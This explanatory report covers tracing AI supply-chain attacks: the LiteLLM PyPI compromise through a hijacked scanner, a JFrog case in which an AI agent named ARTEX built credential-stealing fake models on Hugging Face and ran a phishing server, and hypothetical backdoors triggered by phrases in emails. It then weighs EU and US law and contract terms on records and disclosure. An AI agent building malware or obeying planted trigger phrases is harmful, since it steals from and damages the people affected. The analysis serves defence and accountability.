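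Users had to do the rest of the work by searching their own records. LiteLLM's page includes two scripts, contributed by outsiders, that search the logs of a company's automated builds for the bad versions. The scripts have two weaknesses that are easy to overlook. Their default window runs from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC, ending more than three hours before the official window does. They also treat a log they can't retrieve as a log with no match, so a firm that had already deleted its logs could run a script, see "No matches found" and believe it was safe. A better script would list the missing logs separately so that the firm could check those builds another way.

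A company could have answered the question faster with a bill of materials, but only one generated during the build. If its build tool picked the latest version, a bill from 23 March might have listed 1.82.6 while the program built the next day contained 1.82.8.

### Who learned late

People who had never chosen LiteLLM were the most likely to learn late of the compromise, because agent frameworks and other AI tools can install it automatically as a dependency. If the bank's agent software had done so, the bank could have been running a bad version without recognising the name in the warnings. It would also have had less time to react, since a thief can use stolen keys until their owner replaces them. Uninstalling LiteLLM doesn't undo the theft, so the maintainers told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

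FutureSearch, the outside firm that first reported the attack to PyPI, published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Its initial warning named only version 1.82.8, and it added 1.82.7 at 12:30 UTC, nearly two hours after that version had appeared. Until then, even someone following the news could reasonably have thought they were safe if they had installed 1.82.7.

At 13:03 UTC FutureSearch added that someone using the owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and that hundreds of bots had filled it with spam. It concluded that an attacker very likely controlled the author's accounts. In its notice, LiteLLM said only that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised. But if FutureSearch was right, the attacker had taken over the place where many users would have looked for a warning. Warnings should therefore also appear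 somewhere that the project's accounts can't change. PyPI's quarantine partly served that purpose.

### Stolen publishing rights, taken from the build system

The bad versions did not come out of LiteLLM's normal build process. The maintainers' evidence suggests that the attacker uploaded them straight to PyPI. But the attacker probably got the right to do so from the build system. Dholakia and Jaff's explanation is as follows:

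1. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing its version, so it picked up a compromised copy.
2. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases.
3. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers obtained them.
4. The attackers used them to publish the two versions.

The maintainers, Dholakia and Jaff, presented this in late March as their current understanding, while Google's Mandiant security team was still helping with the forensic work. Other accounts differ in detail. The OSV vulnerability database entry *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) places the scan in a GitHub workflow, whereas the maintainers name CircleCI, a different build service. The maintainers are probably right on this point, since they should know which service they were using.

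A reviewer who read only LiteLLM's source code would have found nothing wrong. Because building and publishing are separate steps, the build system might have had no record of producing the two bad versions, and that absence would have been a useful warning. Users' software could have refused both versions if it had required a signed build record for every release and the signing key had been out of the scanner's reach, as SLSA's Level 3 requires.

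LiteLLM has since begun signing its Docker images. It also planned to separate its build steps and replace long-lived credentials with temporary ones.

Backward tracing got as far as a compromised scanner, which explains how the attacker got in but doesn't identify them. The maintainers believe their case may be linked to a wider compromise of Trivy. An investigator would need records from Trivy's developers to trace it further.

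### An agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, about malicious uploads to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. That day, a new account had posted a fake Llama model containing code that stole credentials and sent them to a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine it was made on and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.

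The leak included an API key (a password that a program uses to reach an online service), a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these, with high confidence, that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive security work. ARTEX was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. The leak also showed that the agent was operating a phishing server.

Five hours after the first upload, the account, now under a new name, uploaded a second fake model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The account kept its identification number, so the new name did little to hide the connection. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine were tests of another way to make a victim's software run the code, two were the fake models, and two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the code had run on a real victim's machine.

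JFrog's evidence identifies the software that did the work but not the person who directed it, who was still unknown when ThreatRoundup wrote about the case on 29 November. The next lead is probably the reseller, which may know who bought the API key. OpenAI might see only the reseller's account, so this investigation would also need customer records from at least one more company. A reseller that takes anonymous payments may have no useful record.

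An attacker could try to exploit this kind of tracing by deliberately leaking someone else's key. That seems unlikely here, given how much the leak revealed about the agent's other operations, but a leaked key alone would be weak grounds for accusing its owner. Other attackers can also easily avoid the mistake by running their tests on a machine with no real credentials.

### The three cases compared

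The three investigations differed in what they identified. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the intrusion to particular models at a particular company, LiteLLM's maintainers found a probable route but named no attacker, and JFrog identified an agent but not its operator. In the Hugging Face and JFrog cases, the link came largely from secrets that should never have left their owners' control. LiteLLM's users had more dependable evidence because its version numbers were public, so anyone with a complete installation log could check it against them without another company's help.

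| Case | Linking identifier | Who held it | Time to attribution | Dependence on luck or goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and OpenAI | Two matching credentials, a hostname and a third-party account | Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part; Organization 1 hosted the account | Seven days after the last recovered action, and four after Hugging Face's disclosure | High: an alert about other activity started OpenAI's search, and both firms shared what they found |
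| LiteLLM | Version numbers and installation times | The maintainers published them; each user held its own installation logs | Three days or so for the probable route; no attacker named | Moderate: an outside firm raised the alarm, and the maintainers relied on users to search their own logs |
| Uploads that JFrog traced | The agent's leaked keys and task list, and an unchanged account number | Hugging Face, in repositories that JFrog could read | Same day for the agent; operator unidentified five days later | Very high: the agent ran its own malicious code on a machine that held real credentials |

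## Legal duties, contracts and the incentive to disclose

Investigators in 2026 got much of their evidence from leaks or voluntary disclosure. A law or contract could make disclosure compulsory, but it would have to overcome some sound business reasons for keeping few or no records.

### Why a supplier may keep poor records

A full record of how the fine-tuning firm trained its model would describe much of what the firm sells. Copyright holders could also learn from it whose work the firm had used and on what terms. If the model harms someone, the claimant's lawyers will ask for the record.

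Suppose the firm expects a 2% chance each year of a £5 million claim over its model. Good records would cost £10,000 a year to keep. They would prove the firm at fault in 30% of such cases and clear it in the rest. Without records, claimants can rarely prove anything, and the firm loses only 10% of cases. Its expected yearly costs are then:

- with records: 0.02 × 0.3 × £5,000,000 + £10,000 = £40,000
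- without records: 0.02 × 0.1 × £5,000,000 = £10,000

In this invented example, the firm saves £30,000 a year by keeping no records. If courts held missing records against it, so that it lost 60% of cases without them, having no records would cost £60,000 and keeping them would be cheaper. The two options would cost the same if it lost 40%. Any law that relies on liability to make firms keep records has to raise their chance of losing without them above a similar break-even point.

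Buyers can also press firms to disclose their records. A careful firm gains by showing its records, since they would nearly always clear it, and buyers can then wonder why other firms refuse. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% reported changing vendors over trust or compliance problems, though that is only about five of 18 respondents. This pressure works only if buyers can check the records, and the bank often can't see who the suppliers are.

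Each company can see only so far along the chain, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the accountability horizon in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*. The bank may see no further than the repackager's page, and it can't request records from a company it has never heard of. Cobbe, Veale and Singh also argue that a system's behaviour often results from several companies' work, so holding one company to account at a time misses part of the cause. Chains also cross borders, which lets firms exploit differences between countries' laws.

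Compulsory disclosure could also do harm. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses, such as medical treatment, if the duties look uncertain or excessive. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or advised the project, and both have an interest in light duties. The worry is still reasonable, particularly for volunteers, because someone who quantises models as a hobby won't negotiate with every bank that downloads one.

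Public records can also help attackers. Published lists of web addresses show them which expired domains to buy, but the same lists let LAION's users delete links to illegal content from their own copies of the dataset. The risk justifies limiting who can see a detailed record, but it is a poor reason not to keep one. The burden of record-keeping also depends on what the law requires. Recording a file hash and a version number costs almost nothing, while an annual audit could cost more than a small project earns.

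### Supplier agreements under the EU AI Act

Most record-keeping duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but National Law Review notes that a system that assesses people's credit is. If the bank built a credit-assessment system on the same model, the bank would be that system's provider, the company with the main legal duties.

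Under Article 25, the bank and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for the system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the law as amended, sets only the general standard that this help must let the provider meet its own obligations. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

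In July 2026, the European Union adopted amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that added AI models by name to the list of supplies. The amendments also made breaches of the cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The article doesn't apply to tools and components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The curator's open dataset is therefore probably exempt, but an open base model isn't, and a volunteer's quantised copy of that model may not be either.

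Schnurr points out that the provider often has no direct contract with companies further up the chain. The operator of a web service may not even know that a high-risk system uses it, because the agent connects to the service only at runtime. Such services are often free to use but rarely open source, so it is unclear from the exemption whether their operators need a written agreement.

A supplier of a complete AI system can avoid disclosure more easily. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not use the system that way. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, under draft Commission guidance, providers of multi-purpose systems should exclude high-risk uses consistently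 in their contracts, documentation and marketing if they want to avoid the high-risk duties themselves. Most providers would presumably rather do that than make these disclosures. The exclusion doesn't expressly cancel the separate duty to make a written agreement, but a supplier can decline to sell.

### Logs and training summaries

Articles 12, 19 and 26 require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and require both the provider and the deployer, the organisation using the system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs under financial services law. Article 12 specifies the contents of logs in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Other providers have to decide for themselves which events matter, so a log could comply and still omit tool descriptions or the source of a memory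 note. Six months may also be too short to trace a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase.

These articles cover how a system runs. Article 53 covers how developers made the general-purpose models underneath, whether or not anyone puts them to a high-risk use. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a developer must:

1. write technical documentation, including the training process, for regulators who ask for it;
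2. give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the minimum information to be given to other companies, including the model's intended tasks, its release date and, subject to the protection of trade secrets, the type and provenance of its training data. The bank cannot obtain the fuller documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them.

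Developers who release a model's weights and usage information under an open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. For many open models, the public summary is therefore the only compulsory account of the training data. It wouldn't help the bank much, because a small bookkeeping website with 250 poisoned pages would almost certainly rank too low to be listed. Under the AI Office's template, large developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

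Article 53 also rarely applies to firms in the middle of the chain. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually takes on these duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 50,000 dialogues uses a tiny fraction of that, and quantisation even less.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but left the dates for Article 53 alone.

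| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and supplier agreements for listed uses, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 53, for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 53, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

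A system already in use before the date the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. If the bank launched its credit system in November 2027 and left the design alone, it might never have to comply. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

### When a record is missing in court

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, comes closer to changing the incentive to keep poor records. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An older system can also come under the new rules if retraining after that date changes it substantially.

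Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date, and some may be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published draft bills. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants may have to rely on older law. Covington (2025) expects the new rules to produce more claims.

The payment to the unknown account would not be one of them. Only people can claim, so the bank can't, and purely financial losses don't count. Suppose instead that the bank gives its customers an assistant app built on the same model. An email containing the odd phrase makes the app delete one customer's family photographs, and there is no backup. The customer could sue the bank as follows:

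1. The customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a record that the photographs vanished just after the app read the email.
2. The court orders the bank to disclose relevant evidence that it has. It can make the bank compile new documents in understandable form, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets.
3. If the bank doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
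4. If the bank complies but the technology still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the customer has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The bank can try to rebut either presumption.

The effect of a missing record depends on who should have had it.

| Missing record | Probable effect on the customer's case |
|---|---|
| The bank has the app's log but withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
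| The app couldn't keep a log, although safety law required one | The court presumes a defect |
| The app kept no log, and no law required one | No automatic presumption, but the customer can argue obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty |
| The fine-tuning firm has lost its dialogues | The bank isn't withholding anything, but the customer can also sue the firm as the maker of a defective component |
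| The repackager, a volunteer, never recorded the quantisation settings | The directive doesn't apply to the volunteer, and the bank answers for the component |
| The curator discarded the web addresses | Little, since a dataset is probably information and not a product |

The developer's position is less clear. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers may still be acting commercially.

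The customer would probably win without any of the upstream records. An app that deletes photographs because of a phrase in an email is unsafe no matter who planted the phrase, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the bank's liability. The missing records matter afterwards, when the bank tries to recover what it paid from whichever company let the backdoor in. The bank has to prove its case under national law without the directive's presumptions, which help only injured people. The directive's disclosure rules also don't cover third parties, so national law determines whether a court can order documents from a firm that nobody has sued.

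The directive therefore gives the bank a strong reason to keep records and to demand them from its suppliers. Suppliers have less reason to keep records, though a firm can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied its model. The fine-tuning firm could prove this if it had kept a signed copy of a clean model.

### American reporting laws

Three US states have laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents or submit to outside checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state and sets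 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such state requirement.

These laws would rarely help the bank. Fraudulent payments are far less severe than the harms the laws address. Under California's definition, even the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The laws also cover only a handful of large developers, not the fine-tuning firms and repackagers between them and the bank.

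More importantly for tracing, the California and New York laws require developers to send the reports to the state, but not to warn the companies that have built on their models. The Illinois law probably doesn't require a warning either. California also exempts the reports from public records requests and publishes only anonymised summaries. A developer could therefore report a compromised model on time while the bank, unaware of the report, kept using it.

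The AI Act goes further, but only for high-risk systems. Once the postponed duties apply, a provider that finds its system doesn't comply must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it (deployers). Deployers must report serious incidents to the provider. Nobody has to warn people who make derivatives of a free model, and it may be impossible to list them.

### What a contract can add

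Contracts can require notice where the law doesn't. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, advice to manufacturers from the law firm Foley, recommends terms that would suit the bank equally well.

| Term | What the supplier promises | Use to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Origin warranty | Its records of the model's origin, data and training are materially accurate and complete | A false record becomes a breach of contract, even if nobody can prove who planted the backdoor |
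| Change notice | To announce retraining, new datasets or new components before they affect live systems | The bank can test the new version first |
| Incident notice | To report compromised components, vulnerabilities and problems with the data | The bank can stop using the model |
| Audit and cooperation | To open its records if inaccurate documentation contributed to a failure | The bank can have someone search the dialogues |
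| Flow-down | To obtain the same information from its own suppliers | The trail can continue past the first company |

An incident notice should contain details the bank can search for. LiteLLM's warning was useful because it gave exact version numbers and times. For a model, the equivalent would be file hashes, the dates when the bad version was available, and any models the supplier knows were made from it.

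Foley warns that a vendor's own word may not be enough in serious litigation or a forensic investigation, and recommends agreeing on how long the vendor keeps its records and who verifies them. How often vendors accept such terms is unclear. A large developer with thousands of customers on standard terms has little reason to rewrite those terms for one bank. A small fine-tuning firm may accept any terms, but its warranty is worth little if it can't pay damages.

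The bank's biggest difficulty is that it downloaded its model for free. It has no negotiated contract with the repackager, and open licences usually disclaim all warranties. It could buy the model directly from the fine-tuning firm and quantise it in-house. That would cost more, but it would give the bank a supplier it could hold to contractual promises and remove one company from the chain.

### Revealing enough to trace a fault

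When a vendor won't disclose details directly, Foley suggests escrow, a third-party security review, or disclosure in tiers under stricter confidentiality. Under escrow, the fine-tuning firm could give an encrypted copy of its dialogues to a neutral record-holder and a signed hash of them to the bank. If the bank later showed that the odd phrase triggers payments, an independent examiner would open the copy and search it. The bank would learn only whether the phrase appears and which contractor number is attached to it.

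Escrow avoids having the main suspect search its own files. The firm could still deposit the wrong dialogues, unless something such as a hardware-signed training record ties the hash to the model. Escrow also creates another store of personal data that thieves could target, and privacy law may require the firm to delete some of it. For a model that approves payments, escrow seems worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

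A record-holder could also match evidence between firms that don't know they share an incident, as Hugging Face and OpenAI didn't at first. Each firm would submit coded versions of suspicious credentials, hostnames and file hashes, and the record-holder would put firms with matching entries in touch. If each firm added a different random number to its entries before coding them, this would protect easily guessed entries such as hostnames, but the same entry from two firms would no longer match. The record-holder could instead code every entry with one secret key, if the firms either trusted it to see the originals or used a cryptographic protocol that hides them.

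A matching service would have saved little time in that case, because both companies would have had to submit the same credential and OpenAI found the stolen ones only on 20 July. It would be more useful where two firms have each seen part of an attack and neither has a reason to contact the other. Competitors might hesitate to join a service that could reveal how often they had been attacked.

Banks already exchange warnings about attacks through FS-ISAC, a members' organisation for the financial industry, and could include model hashes and suspicious phrases in those warnings. This would be a cheap first step, but the warnings wouldn't reach most small AI firms or a volunteer who repackages models.

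Aviation has a way to reduce the fear of self-incrimination. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Under a similar scheme for AI, the fine-tuning firm might admit that it had skipped a check. But a report without names can't connect the bank's payment to the firm's dialogues. The record-holder would have to keep the names and release them under agreed conditions, and a firm that expects a £5 million claim would want some protection in return. It would be easier to justify protecting the firm from regulators' fines than from claims by the people its model had harmed.
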